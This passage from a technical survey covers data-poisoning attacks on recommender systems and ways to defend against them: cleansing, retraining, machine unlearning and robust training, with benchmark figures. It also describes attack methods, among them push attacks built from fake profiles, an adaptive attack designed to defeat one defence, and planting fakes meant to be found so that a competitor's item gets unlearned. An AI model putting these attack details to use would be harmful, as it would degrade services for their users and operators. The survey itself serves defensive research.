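The best weight is 1 for a rating whose loss is below γ and 0 for one whose loss is above it. So this version also keeps or drops each rating, but it sets a limit on the loss instead of fixing the number to drop. With the six accounts above, a limit of 1 would remove only the unusual genuine user.

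The method nevertheless did well in a test with 1,622 Netflix users, 747 films and a bandwagon attack on 20 target films. Nojavan and colleagues applied it to SLIM, a recommender that predicts a user's interest in an item from the user's ratings of other items. They compared it with a version that, for each film separately, drops the 20 per cent of users who fit worst. All figures are hit rates at 5.

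| | Overall, no attack | Overall, 10% attack | Target films, 10% attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SLIM without a defence | 40.2% | 44.5% | 6.7% |
| Trimming 20% of users per film | 19.6% | 21.5% | 0.01% |
| Learnt weights for single entries | 48.1% | 50.6% | 0% |

Both defences kept the target films out of almost everyone's top five, but trimming users halved the overall hit rate even when there was no attack. Learnt weights raised that hit rate, so they evidently improved SLIM's recommendations in general as well as protecting it. Trimming was at a disadvantage because it always removed 20 per cent of users, at least twice the size of any attack in the test. The attackers didn't adapt to either defence. A target hit rate of zero may be too low, since some genuine users might have wanted those films, but the paper gives no target hit rate without an attack for comparison.

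Changing the loss function can also limit large errors. In *Towards Reliable Recommender Systems for Rating Data*, Archimbaud, Alfons and Wilms (2024) replace the squared error with a loss that puts less emphasis on large errors, and they restrict predictions to the available star ratings. They warn that standard outlier rules may discard all one-star or all five-star ratings, because these rules assume continuous measurements. That would be a serious mistake with their Yahoo! Music data, where one star was the most common rating and five stars the second most common when users chose which songs to rate.

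### Rebuilding the matrix from its main patterns

Low-rank reconstruction rebuilds the ratings from their strongest patterns. It changes everyone's data because it doesn't single out any account. It also fills in ratings that users never gave.

Entezari and Papalexakis tested whether their low-rank defence helped by removing the attack or by filling in missing ratings. On MovieLens 100K, they restricted the trained model's vectors to the main patterns in the ratings, and separately added the filled-in ratings a few at a time. Neither change had much effect alone, but together they clearly improved the recommendations. The experiment measured overall quality, so it doesn't show which change pushed the target items down.

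On Gowalla data without an attack, removing the accounts that the classifier flagged lowered the overall hit rate by only 0.1 percentage points. Reconstructing the matrix in patches of size 300 lowered it by 0.75 points, and reconstructing the whole matrix at a rank of 3,500 lowered it by 4.7 points. Deletion reduced the hit rate least here, but the classifier had needed labelled fake accounts.

Reconstruction also has trouble with large groups of similar fakes, because it discards weak, scattered patterns, and hundreds of accounts with nearly the same ratings form a strong one. *Matrix completion with column manipulation* (2011) addresses this by treating the data as a low-rank matrix of honest ratings plus some entirely corrupted columns, each belonging to one user. In one simulation where all the corrupted columns were identical, trimming the data before reconstruction often greatly reduced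 the error for the honest columns. However, the artificial matrix had a rank of only two, which is far simpler than real tastes.

### Who pays for deleted data

Neither the student paper nor the one by Nojavan and colleagues reports how the harm from deleting data varies by type of user. Some users are probably harmed more than others, because a method that deletes data that fits the model badly will mostly affect users the model already serves badly.

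Suppose 2,000 of the example service's genuine users love silent films, and 600 of the 1,000 false alarms fall on them. Cleansing then removes 30 per cent of this group from the training data, but only 0.4 per cent of the other genuine users. If the group's hit rate drops from 40 to 30 per cent, the overall hit rate falls by only 0.2 percentage points, which an operator could easily overlook. The next model will probably fit the group worse, so the next round of cleansing may flag more of its members.

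A filter that treats young accounts or short histories as suspicious will exclude many new users. Trimming within each account also hurts them. If 20 per cent of each account's ratings are trimmed, someone with ten ratings loses the two that the model predicted worst. Those may be the most informative about how this person's taste differs from other people's.

Entezari and Papalexakis's view that flagging genuine users is harmless is therefore true at best on average. An operator can check whether particular groups are harmed by comparing flagging rates and recommendation quality across users grouped by, for example, account age, number of ratings and favourite genre.

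### Starting again from the old model

To save time, an operator may start retraining from the existing vectors instead of from random numbers. This can preserve the attack's effects even if the filtered matrix contains no fakes, because the existing vectors were learned from the poisoned data and the limited number of training passes may not fully correct them.

A simplified calculation shows which items are most at risk. Suppose an attack has raised a target's predicted rating by one star. The user vectors stay fixed, all have length 1 and point the same way, and each genuine rating of the target corrects 0.5 per cent of the remaining error. After n such corrections, 0.995ⁿ of the error is left. The operator makes five passes through the data:

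- With 200 genuine ratings, the target gets 1,000 corrections, and less than 1 per cent of the error remains.
- With four genuine ratings, it gets 20 corrections, and about 90 per cent remains.
- With no genuine ratings, it gets no corrections, and its vector stays where the attack left it.

When retraining starts from the poisoned vectors, obscure items, which are also the easiest to promote, recover most slowly. More training passes would help, but matrix factorisation can have several stable solutions, and the model may settle on a different one than it would have reached from random values. Starting from random values avoids both problems but requires a full training run.

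Even retraining from scratch doesn't remove everything the attack caused. If the attack shows an item to 1,800 extra users a week and 5 per cent of them click on it, eight weeks produce about 720 clicks from real people, which a filter for fake accounts will leave in. Adamopoulos (2024), in *The Spillover Effect of Fraudulent Reviews on Product Recommendations*, found that fraudulent reviews continued to distort recommendations long after the platform had detected and removed all of them, and designed a simple correction for collaborative filtering that reduced the effect. An operator who records which recommendations led to which clicks could at least give less weight to clicks that the poisoned model prompted.

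### Checking the result without clean data

Checking whether recommendations improve after cleansing can give a misleading result. In Nojavan and colleagues' experiment, the attack raised SLIM's overall hit rate because the fake accounts also gave top marks to popular films that many genuine users liked. Removing those accounts would therefore appear to make the recommendations worse. The result also depends on the measure used. Trimming users lowered the mean absolute error from 2.2 to 1.2 on clean data but halved the hit rate.

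*Stability of matrix factorization for collaborative filtering* (2012) proves that the prediction error for honest users stays acceptable if there are few enough fake users, and argues that matrix factorisation withstands targeted attacks better than methods based on similar users. But the prediction error is an average over many ratings, which can hide a successful attack, as it did in Lam and Riedl's experiment.

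The operator also has to know how much predictions vary without an attack. In Yu and colleagues' tests, the target's predicted rating was still shifted by 0.3 to 0.4 stars after their method had identified every fake user and ignored that user's rating of the target. This shift did not grow when the attack was five times as large, so it may reflect differences between training runs more than the fake users' ratings of other items. Training the model twice on the same data with different random starting values would show how large those differences are.

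The operator can also retrain once without the flagged accounts and several times without an equal number of randomly chosen accounts of similar age and activity. If a few items lose far more exposure when the flagged accounts are removed, those accounts had been increasing the items' exposure. Shams and Leith's measure of how far an item's vector moves could help find these items. They are worth investigating, but the result doesn't prove fraud, since removing all the genuine fans of an obscure singer would have the same effect on the singer's albums.

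The operator can estimate how many fake profiles the filter misses by adding, say, 100 simulated ones to a private copy of the data, running the whole procedure, and counting how many remain. The operator can also check whether the target item returns to its former rank. If the filter removes 90 of the 100, its recall for that type of attack is probably between 83 and 94 per cent. The test provides little information about other types of attack.

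Investigators can estimate the filter's recall in a real attack from evidence the filter didn't use. Suppose they identify 100 fake accounts from payment records alone, and the filter had already removed 80 of them. If payment records are equally likely to expose the fakes the filter caught and those it missed, the filter's recall is about 80 per cent. But careless attackers are easier to catch by either method, so the true figure is probably lower.

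An operator can also collect a small set of reference ratings in which attackers can't choose which items they rate. Archimbaud and colleagues use a second set of Yahoo! Music ratings in which each participant rated ten songs drawn at random from 1,000. If the example service ran such a survey and all 500 fake accounts took part, only about five of them would be assigned the target item. The operator could then look for items whose predicted ratings from the retrained model are much higher than their survey ratings. Some gap is normal because people mostly choose items they expect to like. Yahoo!'s users often gave high ratings to songs they picked themselves, but rarely to songs assigned at random. If the gap is far larger for one item than for similar items, fake ratings that the filter missed may still be raising its predicted rating.

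## Can a poisoned model be repaired after the attack is found?

Retraining on the filtered matrix gives the operator a model built without the fakes the filter caught. Until retraining finishes, users keep getting recommendations from the poisoned model. For *ERASE*, Lubitzsch, de Rijke and Schelter (2026) interviewed senior team leaders at European companies whose recommenders have millions of users. They said that deletions reach their models only at the next weekly or monthly retraining, and that a training run can take up to a day. They were also unsure whether faster methods would be efficient enough to use.

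If the example service retrains once a month and finds an attack halfway through the month, the target stays in the top ten of an extra 1,800 users for another two weeks. Most of this delay comes from the monthly schedule. An operator who removes the fakes and retrains immediately waits about a day, and can block the target item in the meantime. Blocking leaves the model's other errors in place and hides the item from people who want it, but that may be acceptable for one day.

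A faster repair therefore saves roughly a day per attack. That matters more to a marketplace that finds new fakes every day, because it can't start a day-long training run for each batch. Speed also matters more for privacy requests, which are the main reason researchers developed these methods. Lubitzsch and colleagues point out that no privacy rule sets a deadline for removing spam.

### Exact and approximate unlearning

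Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if certain records had never been in its training data, without retraining it in full. Training usually starts from random numbers, so two runs on the same data produce different models. Unlearning is therefore called exact if the unlearned model has the same probability distribution as a model retrained from scratch on the remaining data.

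Approximate unlearning allows a tolerance, which two numbers describe:

probability after unlearning ≤ e^ε × probability after retraining + δ

The same must hold with the two probabilities swapped. For example, if ε = 0.1, δ = 0.01 and retraining produces a certain kind of model 20 per cent of the time, unlearning must produce that kind between about 17 and 23 per cent of the time. If ε and δ are both zero, unlearning is exact.

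Most approximate unlearning methods have not been proven to meet any particular tolerance. Comparing the unlearned model's parameters with a retrained model's is also inconclusive, because two retrained models can have very different parameters. Researchers therefore check whether the unlearned model behaves like a retrained one, and the result depends on which behaviour they measure.

### Retraining only the affected part

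RecEraser, a method from 2022, achieves exact unlearning by limiting how much of the model each record can affect.

1. Divide the data into parts of similar size, called shards, keeping similar users or items together.
2. Train a separate recommender on each shard.
3. Train a small component that combines the recommenders' predictions.
4. To delete a record, take it out of its shard, retrain that shard's recommender, and then retrain the combining component.

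With ten shards, deleting one account takes about a tenth of the computation of a full training run, plus the last step. Deleting a whole attack takes far more. If the fake accounts are assigned to shards at random, five of them affect about four shards on average, and 20 affect about nine. The 500 fakes on the example service would almost certainly affect all ten, so the operator would have to retrain everything. Putting similar users in the same shard reduces the retraining if the fakes resemble each other, but well-disguised fakes end up scattered among the real users they imitate.

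The operator also has to set up the shards before the attack. Each recommender then learns from only part of the data, which is a drawback when the rating matrix is mostly empty. *ERASE* leaves RecEraser out of its tests because the method's running time depends on the size of the training set, which makes it too slow for frequent small deletions.

### Moving the parameters back

SCIF, a 2023 method, changes the trained model directly. It uses an influence function, which estimates how the parameters would have differed without certain training records. The basic calculation has three steps.

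1. Calculate how strongly the records to be deleted pull on each parameter. This is the gradient of their loss.
2. Calculate how strongly the remaining records resist a change in the parameters. This is the curvature of their loss, which the Hessian matrix describes.
3. Divide the pull by the resistance to find out how far the deleted records have moved the parameters, and move them back by that amount.

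The item from the first section, with 50 genuine ratings averaging 3.2 and 20 fake five-star ratings, shows how this works. Suppose the model is a single number for the item, and the loss is half the squared error, summed over the ratings. Training sets the number to the average of all 70 ratings, 3.71. Each fake rating contributes a gradient of size 5 − 3.71 = 1.29, so together they contribute about 25.7. Each genuine rating adds 1 to the curvature, for a total of 50. The fakes therefore raised the number by 25.7/50 = 0.51, and subtracting this gives 3.20, the genuine average. An operator who used the curvature for all 70 ratings would subtract only 0.37 and leave the item at 3.35.

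The correction is exact here because the loss is quadratic. In matrix factorisation, the model multiplies user vectors by item vectors, so the curvature of the loss changes as the parameters move, and a single step is accurate only if the change is small. The method also assumes that training had run to completion, so that the records' pulls on the parameters balanced, and that the operator knows which records to delete.

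The Hessian has one row and one column for each parameter. A model with 100,000 users, 10,000 items and 32 numbers for each would have 3.5 million parameters and a Hessian with 12 trillion entries. SCIF avoids writing the matrix out by solving the third step through repeated approximation, and it updates only some of the parameters. It also includes a sample of the remaining records in the step, so that the model doesn't lose what it learnt from them:

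new parameters = old parameters − H⁻¹ × gradient of [(loss on modified records − loss on deleted records + loss on a sample of kept records) / number of records]

Here H is the Hessian, and the modified records are edited versions of the deleted ones, such as a shopping history without one purchase.

Which parameters an unlearning method updates affects how well it can repair a poisoned model. For models with explicit user vectors, such as matrix factorisation, the version of SCIF in *ERASE* updates the user vectors, which makes sense when a user wants the service to forget a purchase. But a push attack does its damage through the target item's vector, and updating only the user vectors would leave that vector where the attack moved it. *ERASE* doesn't test this case, because its spam experiments cover only recommenders that predict a user's next click or next shopping basket.

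### How well does it work on spam?

In those experiments, fake users clicked on items the attacker wanted to promote and on other items as cover. Their interactions made up 1 per cent of the training set. Each unlearning algorithm received the fake users in batches of 256 and repaired the model after each batch. Lubitzsch and colleagues then measured recommendation quality with nDCG at 20. The score rises the closer the user's actual next choices are to the top of a 20-item list, up to a maximum of 100.

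The table shows this score for the best recommender on each data set. Fanchuan, Kookmin and Seif are general unlearning methods from a 2023 competition. Fanchuan makes the model's output on the fakes as uninformative as possible, Kookmin resets a small share of the parameters to their values before training, and Seif adds random noise to the parameters. All three also train the model further on some of the remaining data.

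| | Dunnhumby (retail) | TaFeng (groceries) | RSC15 (online shop) | NowP (music) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poisoned model | 10.07 | 12.13 | 41.41 | 76.97 |
| Retrained without the fakes | 9.58 | 12.22 | 42.27 | 81.35 |
| SCIF | 10.07 | 12.08 | 42.27 | 77.58 |
| Fanchuan | 10.53 | 11.36 | 32.76 | 67.53 |
| Kookmin | 10.05 | 11.97 | 33.94 | 53.11 |
| Seif | 9.85 | 10.80 | 0.04 | 62.37 |
| Time to retrain | 78 min | 505 min | 1,442 min | 1,288 min |
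| Time per batch with SCIF | 0.4 min | 0.7 min | 1.2 min | 129 min |

There was hardly anything to repair on the first two data sets. The poisoned model was slightly better than the retrained one on Dunnhumby and less than 1 per cent worse on TaFeng. SCIF's result on Dunnhumby is counted as 5 per cent better than retraining, but the poisoned model had the same result without any repair.

The best evidence for SCIF comes from RSC15, where the attack lowered the recommender's performance by 0.86 points and SCIF recovered the full loss. For the three other recommenders in the test, SCIF also came within 0.04 points of retraining. Some of the recovery may come from the genuine records in SCIF's update rather than from removing the fake ones.

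On NowP, SCIF closed only 14 per cent of the gap between the poisoned and the retrained model. Across all four recommenders, the figure ranged from 4 to 22 per cent. The attack may not account for the whole gap, because the retrained version of the recommender in the table trained for 1,288 minutes on average and the poisoned version for 409.

The general methods performed badly when they had to process many batches. Seif adds fresh noise with each batch, and its short repair phase can't undo the accumulated damage, so the RSC15 model became useless. Kookmin did well on the two data sets with few batches but lost a fifth of the score on RSC15. Lubitzsch and colleagues suggest that its resets also changed parameters for popular items, which the spammers had mixed in with their targets. Three other methods, designed for graph neural networks, were also unstable. On the RSC15 recommender in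 the table, two of them diverged and the third reduced the score to 13.3.

SCIF has a similar weakness when batches are too small. In a separate test on part of RSC15, it scored about 33.5 with batches of 16 or more users, 30.5 with batches of four, and between 1 and 2 with batches of one or two. Using SCIF to remove fake accounts one at a time, as investigators confirm them, could therefore ruin the model. An operator would do better to collect the fakes and remove them together.

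The times in the table are also for a single batch, so cleaning up after a larger attack would take longer. RSC15 contains 9.2 million sessions. If the attack added 1 per cent as many, the fakes would fill about 360 batches. SCIF would take about seven and a half hours to process them, compared with 24 hours for retraining. For GRU4Rec, another recommender in the test, SCIF would take eleven hours and retraining six. SCIF would finish sooner for the example service, whose 500 fakes fit into two batches.

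Lubitzsch and colleagues consider a method ready for use if it is at least 1,000 times faster than retraining and about as effective, for instance within 1 per cent. They conclude that most current methods miss this target. Effectiveness here means restoring the overall quality of recommendations. A push attack may barely affect overall quality, so a method could meet the target without moving the promoted items back down.

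### Measuring the promoted item

A second benchmark from the same group does measure this. *Neighborhood-Aware Unlearning for Generative Recommendation* (Lubitzsch, Tang and colleagues, October 2026) studies recommenders that generate an item much as a language model generates a word. Each item has an identifier made up of several codes, some of which it shares with similar items. The model predicts the codes one after another, and the item's probability is the product of the codes' probabilities.

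Suppose two lipsticks have the same first two codes. The promoted one has a probability of 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.020, and the other 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.010. If unlearning halves the probability of the first code, it halves the probability of both lipsticks, even though the attack promoted only one. In matrix factorisation, each item has its own vector, so lowering one item's score doesn't directly lower its neighbours' scores.

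Neighborhood-Aware Unlearning (NAU) tries to prevent this by training the poisoned model briefly on a combined loss:

loss on kept data − 0.1 × loss on fake data + 0.01 × separation + 0.01 × neighbourhood

The minus sign makes the model worse at predicting what the fake users did. The separation term is large when the model ranks the promoted item close to or above the item a genuine user chose next. The neighbourhood term is large when the model gives little probability to the eight items most similar to the promoted one, so minimising this term protects those items.

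The researchers tested this on Amazon data for beauty products, sports goods and toys. They added fake users equal to 1 per cent of the real ones (226 for the beauty data). Each fake history contained the target item once, among fillers drawn from the most popular fifth of items. They ran 15 attacks per data set, with unpopular, average and popular targets. The next table shows how many percentage points the target's hit rate at 10 was from that of a retrained model. "Forget and repair" is NAU without the last two terms.

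| | Beauty | Sports | Toys |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hit rate after retraining | 0.072% | 0.139% | 0.073% |
| Distance from it: poisoned model | 0.902 | 0.168 | 0.221 |
| SCIF | 1.309 | 0.467 | 1.232 |
| Forget and repair | 0.106 | 0.137 | 0.195 |
| NAU | 0.081 | 0.138 | 0.074 |

SCIF, the most reliable method in *ERASE*, left the target's hit rate further from the retrained model's than the attack had. Yet on the sports data it kept 99.8 per cent of the retrained model's overall quality, so it would have counted as a success by the measure used in *ERASE*. The two studies used different recommenders, so SCIF may have lowered the promoted items' exposure in *ERASE*, but that paper doesn't show that it did. Continuing to train the poisoned model on clean data didn't work either. On the toy data, this increased the gap between the target's hit rate and the retrained model's from 0.221 to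 0.823 points.

NAU took 3.9 seconds on the beauty data, while retraining took 15,586 seconds (over four hours). The repaired model's overall quality was between 96.2 and 101.8 per cent of the retrained model's. This is weak evidence that the repair worked, because the poisoned model was already between 95.4 and 100 per cent. The target hit rate is stronger evidence. For targets of average popularity on the beauty data, the attack raised it from zero to 0.75 per cent, and NAU brought it back to zero.

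However, a repaired model should recommend the target as often as the retrained model does, and that rate is not always zero. If a model never recommended the target, its distance from the retrained model would equal the retrained model's own hit rate, which is in the first row of the table. NAU's distances are almost the same as that row, so it seems to have suppressed the targets instead of restoring their normal hit rates. On the sports data, this left NAU hardly closer to the retrained model than the poisoned model was. In a further test with a different kind of item code, popular beauty products had a hit rate of 0.44 per cent after retraining and zero after NAU. Lubitzsch and colleagues acknowledge the problem and think the separation term is the likely cause.

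An attacker could exploit such a repair, like the routine removal of targeted items, by promoting a competitor's product with fakes that are meant to be found. *ERASE* also warns that attackers might submit interactions so that the platform will later unlearn them. Retraining from scratch carries much less of this risk, because the product's final ranking depends on the genuine ratings.

The test also shows how an overall score can hide harm to similar items. Among the beauty users, 523 next chose an item that shared its first code with a target of average popularity. Forget and repair and NAU both kept 97 per cent of the retrained model's quality among all users, but among these 523, forget and repair kept 87 per cent and NAU reached 108 per cent. The retrained model placed the right item in the top ten for only about 30 of them, so a few users can shift the result a lot, but the 95 per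 cent interval for NAU's lead runs from 9 to 36 points. NAU did better in eight of the nine combinations of data set and target popularity, although only two of the differences were statistically clear.

The poisoned model also scored 87 per cent among these users, so the attack probably caused the damage, which forget and repair failed to undo. The score rose to 167 per cent with ten times the weight on the neighbourhood term and no separation term, but a score above 100 per cent isn't a return to normal either. Items similar to the promoted one may include other products from the same seller, who could then benefit from the repair.

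NAU removed each attack in a single request. The paper leaves repeated requests, which caused most of the failures in *ERASE*, to future work.

### When some of the fakes stay in the data

Both benchmarks give the unlearning algorithm every injected record and no genuine ones, but an operator has only the records that a detector flagged. On the example service, the detector misses 50 fakes, so even exact unlearning produces a model whose training data still includes them.

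In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) tested how repair depends on the share of poisoned data that has been found, using image classification. They added a patch of white pixels to 500 of 50,000 small pictures and labelled all 500 as the same class. A model trained on this data assigns any picture with the patch to that class. They then gave several unlearning methods between 10 and 100 per cent of the poisoned pictures, and also retrained the model from scratch without those pictures. Retraining did not help until at least 80 per cent of the poisoned pictures were known. The trend was similar when the attack was a fifth as large.

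The all-or-nothing result depends on the attack. When the researchers instead swapped labels between two classes, such as cats and dogs, retraining improved the model steadily as they revealed more of the wrong labels.

One method, selective synaptic dampening, removed the effect of the white patch when only 10 per cent of the poison had been identified. It finds parameters that matter far more for the known poison than for the training data as a whole, and shrinks them. For example, if a parameter's importance is 50 for the known poison and 2 for the whole training set, the method might multiply it by 2/50 = 0.04. Because the method doesn't train on the remaining data, the model can't relearn the effect from undiscovered poison. But the method did nothing against the swapped labels, and in the patch test it lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by an average of 8.9 percentage points.

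*Potion* (Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup, 2024) improved on this method, which the same researchers had devised. They made the measure of importance less sensitive to extreme values and set the strength of the dampening by tracking how the model's answers on the known poison changed. In their tests, they poisoned between 0.2 and 2 per cent of the pictures in two data sets and revealed between one and all of the poisoned pictures to the repair methods. On average, retraining removed 41 per cent of the poison's effect, the original method 83 per cent and the new one 94 per cent. The new method also reduced the average loss of accuracy from the original's 5.7 per cent to 1.4 per cent.

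These figures may not apply to recommenders. No genuine picture contains the white patch, so no clean example counteracts the poisoned ones, and 100 poisoned pictures can have about the same effect as 500. A promoted item usually has some genuine ratings, which count for more as the fake ones are removed. The following table shows how much the item's average depends on the number of genuine ratings. In each case, the genuine ratings average 3.2, the attack adds 20 five-star ratings, and the operator removes some of them and recalculates the item's average.

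| Genuine ratings | Rise due to the attack | Undone if half the fakes are found | If 80% are found | If 95% are found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 0.07 stars | 49% | 79% | 95% |
| 50 | 0.51 stars | 42% | 74% | 93% |
| 2 | 1.64 stars | 8% | 27% | 63% |

For items with many ratings, removing fake ratings helps almost in proportion to the share found. Items with few ratings behave more like the poisoned pictures, since a handful of remaining fakes can still outweigh the genuine ratings. Recommendation lists add a threshold, because an item needs only to outscore the tenth-best item to enter a top ten. Partly lowering its score may therefore remove it from most lists or from hardly any.

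Entezari and Papalexakis's Gowalla experiment is the closest thing to a direct test on a recommender. Removing about 85 per cent of the fakes undid about four fifths of the attack's effect, which is near the proportional result in the table and much better than the image studies would suggest. But the experiment covered only one attack on one data set, and the attack was not designed to survive a partial clean-up. *IndirectAD* suggests that the fakes left after a partial clean-up could still do damage, because its attack worked with fakes equal to about 0.05 per cent of users, the same share as the 50 that the detector misses on the example service.

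Goel and colleagues also assume that the known poison is a random sample of all the poison. This is reasonable if investigators carefully inspect a random part of the data, but not if they find the crudest fake accounts first. In that case, a method that generalises from the known fakes to the hidden ones, as dampening does, may remove the effect of the crude accounts but not of the better-disguised ones.

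False alarms are another problem, which Goel and colleagues mention but do not test. If the example service retrains without the 1,000 genuine users its detector flags, the model only loses what it would have learned from them. NAU and similar methods instead train the model to predict the flagged accounts' choices badly, which would push it away from the real tastes of these and similar users.

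## What can be done without identifying the fake data?

The repairs in the previous section need a list of fake records. Robust training limits the harm of fake data without such a list, and the operator doesn't need to know when the attack began or which item it promotes. The evidence for most robust training methods comes from experiments with particular attacks. A method called PORE instead provides certified robustness, a proven bound on the harm that a given number of fake profiles can do, whatever they contain.

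### Adversarial training

Adversarial training prepares a model for disturbances by adding them during training. For recommenders, the disturbance is usually a small change Δ to the learned vectors. At each step, the algorithm looks for the change that does the most damage, and then adjusts the vectors so that even this change does little:

minimise, over all vectors, the largest loss(vectors + Δ) for any Δ no longer than ε

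*Securing Recommender System via Cooperative Training* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested adversarial training on matrix factorisation, with fake accounts equal to 3 per cent of users and five unpopular target films. On MovieLens-1M, the AUSH attack raised the targets' hit rate at 50 from zero to 98.1 per cent, and adversarial training lowered it only to 96.4 per cent. The defence also made recommendations less accurate. The attack had reduced the overall hit rate from 10.3 to 8.1 per cent, and the defence reduced it further, to 3.6 per cent.

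*Toward Robust Recommendation via Real-time Vicinal Defense* (Xu, Wu and Lian, 2024) reports more success with a related version on the same films. It cut the targets' hit rate from 97.6 to 2.9 per cent under a random attack, but only from 99.8 to 50.1 per cent under an average attack. It gave no protection on Yelp data, where the hit rate at 500 rose with the defence from 97.5 to 98.3 per cent under a random attack and from 16.3 to 97.8 per cent under an average attack.

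The weak protection makes sense because adversarial training is designed for a small Δ, which resembles noise in a model that is roughly right. But if an obscure film has four genuine ratings and 181 fake ones, nearly all the evidence about it is fake. The model's vector for the film is then already wrong, and adversarial training makes the model stable around that wrong answer.

The size of ε is also hard to choose. Wang, Wu and colleagues capped it at 0.03, because more noise makes a model more robust but less accurate. A fixed cap affects users unequally, because a change of 0.03 is 30 per cent of a vector of length 0.1 but 1 per cent of a vector of length 3. PamaCF, a 2024 method, addresses this by scaling the disturbance to each user.

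Adversarial poisoning training (APT), from 2021, changes the data instead of the vectors. The operator adds simulated profiles of its own, but chooses them to lower the model's training loss:

minimise, over all vectors and all simulated profiles, the loss on (recorded data + simulated profiles)

The simulated profiles strengthen patterns the model has already learnt and reduce the attacker's share of the data. This should help if most of those patterns come from genuine users. But if an item's ratings are mostly fake, the simulated profiles that lower the loss may well match the attacker's ratings.

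### Three models that supply each other with ratings

Triple Cooperative Defense (TCD) also adds data, by filling in some of the missing ratings. *Towards Robust Recommender Systems via Triple Cooperative Defense* (Wang, Lian and colleagues, 2022) argues that recommenders are easy to mislead largely because they have so few ratings to learn from.

1. Train three matrix factorisation models on the recorded ratings, fakes included.
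2. Have two of the models predict the ratings that users haven't given, and round each prediction to a whole number of stars.
3. Where the two rounded predictions match, add the result to the third model's training data as a pseudo-rating.
4. Train the third model on the recorded ratings and the pseudo-ratings.
5. Repeat with the models in different roles. After training, use any one of the three to make recommendations.

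Suppose a film has four genuine ratings averaging 3 and 28 fake five-star ratings, which raise its average to 4.75. If two models both predict three stars for 600 genuine users who haven't rated the film, the third model learns from 632 ratings averaging about 3.1. But if both predict five stars, their predictions strengthen the attack by adding 600 five-star ratings under genuine users' names.

Wang, Lian and colleagues expect the first outcome to be more common. They reason that attackers struggle to reproduce the real distribution of ratings, so models fit the fake profiles less consistently and their predictions for those profiles agree less often. Their 2022 results support this. Against five existing attacks on unpopular films in MovieLens-1M, TCD reduced the targets' hit rate at 50 from more than 65 per cent to between 2.4 and 3.5 per cent.

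TCD also improved the recommendations. In the 2024 tests on MovieLens 100K, the overall hit rate at 50 was 23.6 per cent with no attack or defence, and 31.8 per cent with TCD under an average attack. On MovieLens-1M, it rose from 10.3 to 12.6 per cent. However, the undefended model was weak compared with the recommender in SemanticShield's tests on the same films, which had an overall hit rate at 50 of 34.7 per cent. The set-ups differ, but a better recommender might gain less from pseudo-ratings. TCD requires training three models on a much larger data set, but it doesn't delay recommendations.

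### An attack designed to beat the defence

Few robust training methods have been tested against an adaptive attacker, but Wang, Wu and colleagues designed an attack to beat TCD. They started with CoAttack, which trains a substitute model on both real and fake data and also trains it to recommend the target. Each fake account then rates the items that the trained model predicts the account would like best. In the adaptive version, GCoAttack, the substitute consists of three models that use TCD. The attacker had 40 per cent of the data and knew the algorithm, but not the real model's parameters.

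The table gives the hit rate at 50 of unpopular targets, first without a defence and then with TCD. Without an attack, the hit rate was zero on all three data sets.

| | FilmTrust | MovieLens 100K | MovieLens-1M |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUSH | 3.6% → 0.5% | 28.2% → 0.1% | 98.1% → 3.4% |
| CoAttack | 44.3% → 1.2% | 89.8% → 0.1% | 99.0% → 80.5% |
| GCoAttack | 72.6% → 3.6% | 98.7% → 0.7% | 99.8% → 86.4% |

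TCD withstood the adaptive attack on the two small data sets and failed on the large one. When the targets were random films from MovieLens-1M, GCoAttack reached a hit rate of 30.0 per cent without a defence and 36.6 per cent with TCD. The pseudo-ratings may have reinforced the attack there, as in the second outcome above.

Adaptation explains only a small part of the failure, because CoAttack, which wasn't adapted to TCD, did almost as well. The earlier attacks had been too weak to reveal the problem. TCD may also have failed because Wang, Wu and colleagues, to save time, used only 20 per cent of the pseudo-ratings on MovieLens-1M, but all of them on the smaller datasets. They found that TCD generally protects better with more pseudo-ratings, and judged 20 to 30 per cent sufficient. The results for CoAttack and GCoAttack suggest that this is too few. Using them all would take even longer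 on a large service.

### Fine-tuning on a user's neighbours

Xu and colleagues leave training unchanged and intervene when the service makes a recommendation. Their method, Real-time Vicinal Defense (RVD), has four steps for each user:

1. Find the k users whose vectors are closest to this user's.
2. Train the model a little further on those neighbours' data alone.
3. Make the recommendations.
4. Restore the model's original parameters before the next user's turn.

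Fake accounts are rare, so most of a user's neighbours should be genuine, and the extra training should weaken what the model learnt from fakes elsewhere. If the fakes were scattered at random, about 70 per cent of users would have no fake among their 12 neighbours (k = 12) when fake accounts equal 3 per cent of genuine users.

The tests used matrix factorisation and seven existing attacks, each promoting five unpopular items. On MovieLens-1M, RVD kept the targets' top-50 hit rate to 4.2 per cent or less against six of the attacks, but MixInf, an attack from 2023, still reached 56.4 per cent. With other recommenders, RVD kept MixInf's hit rate to between 1.6 and 25.2 per cent. On Yelp data, RVD left the top-500 hit rate between 14.8 and 19.8 per cent, which was no improvement for the average attack. The trimming method from 2010 kept that rate to about 1 per cent for random and average attacks.

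All seven attacks predate RVD, so none was designed to place fake profiles among the neighbours of its target users. An attacker could do this by copying those users' tastes. Fake profiles can also be too typical, as Wang and Du's were, which would put them near the centre of the user population and make them neighbours of many users. Xu and colleagues' plots show that MixInf's profiles mix with those of real users, which fits this explanation. But the plots show the same for PGA, an older attack whose hit rate RVD reduced to 0.4 per cent.

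RVD also comes with a theorem, which states that after enough extra training, the model's loss on the neighbours' data comes close to the lowest possible. The theorem doesn't bound the target's hit rate, and if some neighbours are fake, the model fits them well too. The proof also assumes a convex loss function, which has no separate valleys where training can get stuck, but the loss of matrix factorisation isn't convex.

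Accuracy mostly held up. For matrix factorisation under the AUSH attack, it rose from 7.2 to 8.8 per cent on MovieLens-1M and from 31.4 to 32.5 per cent on Yelp. But the accuracy of NSVD, another recommender, fell from 17.1 to 13.8 per cent under a random attack on MovieLens-1M.

But overall accuracy doesn't show what happens to obscure items. Extra training on 12 people's data favours what those people have rated, which will rarely include an unpopular film. All the targets had a hit rate of zero without an attack, so a method that suppressed every unpopular item would have scored perfectly. Wang, Wu and colleagues' tests with random targets are more informative. On MovieLens 100K, those films had a hit rate of 5.4 per cent without an attack, and TCD kept it between 4.9 and 5.4 per cent under the five oldest attacks.

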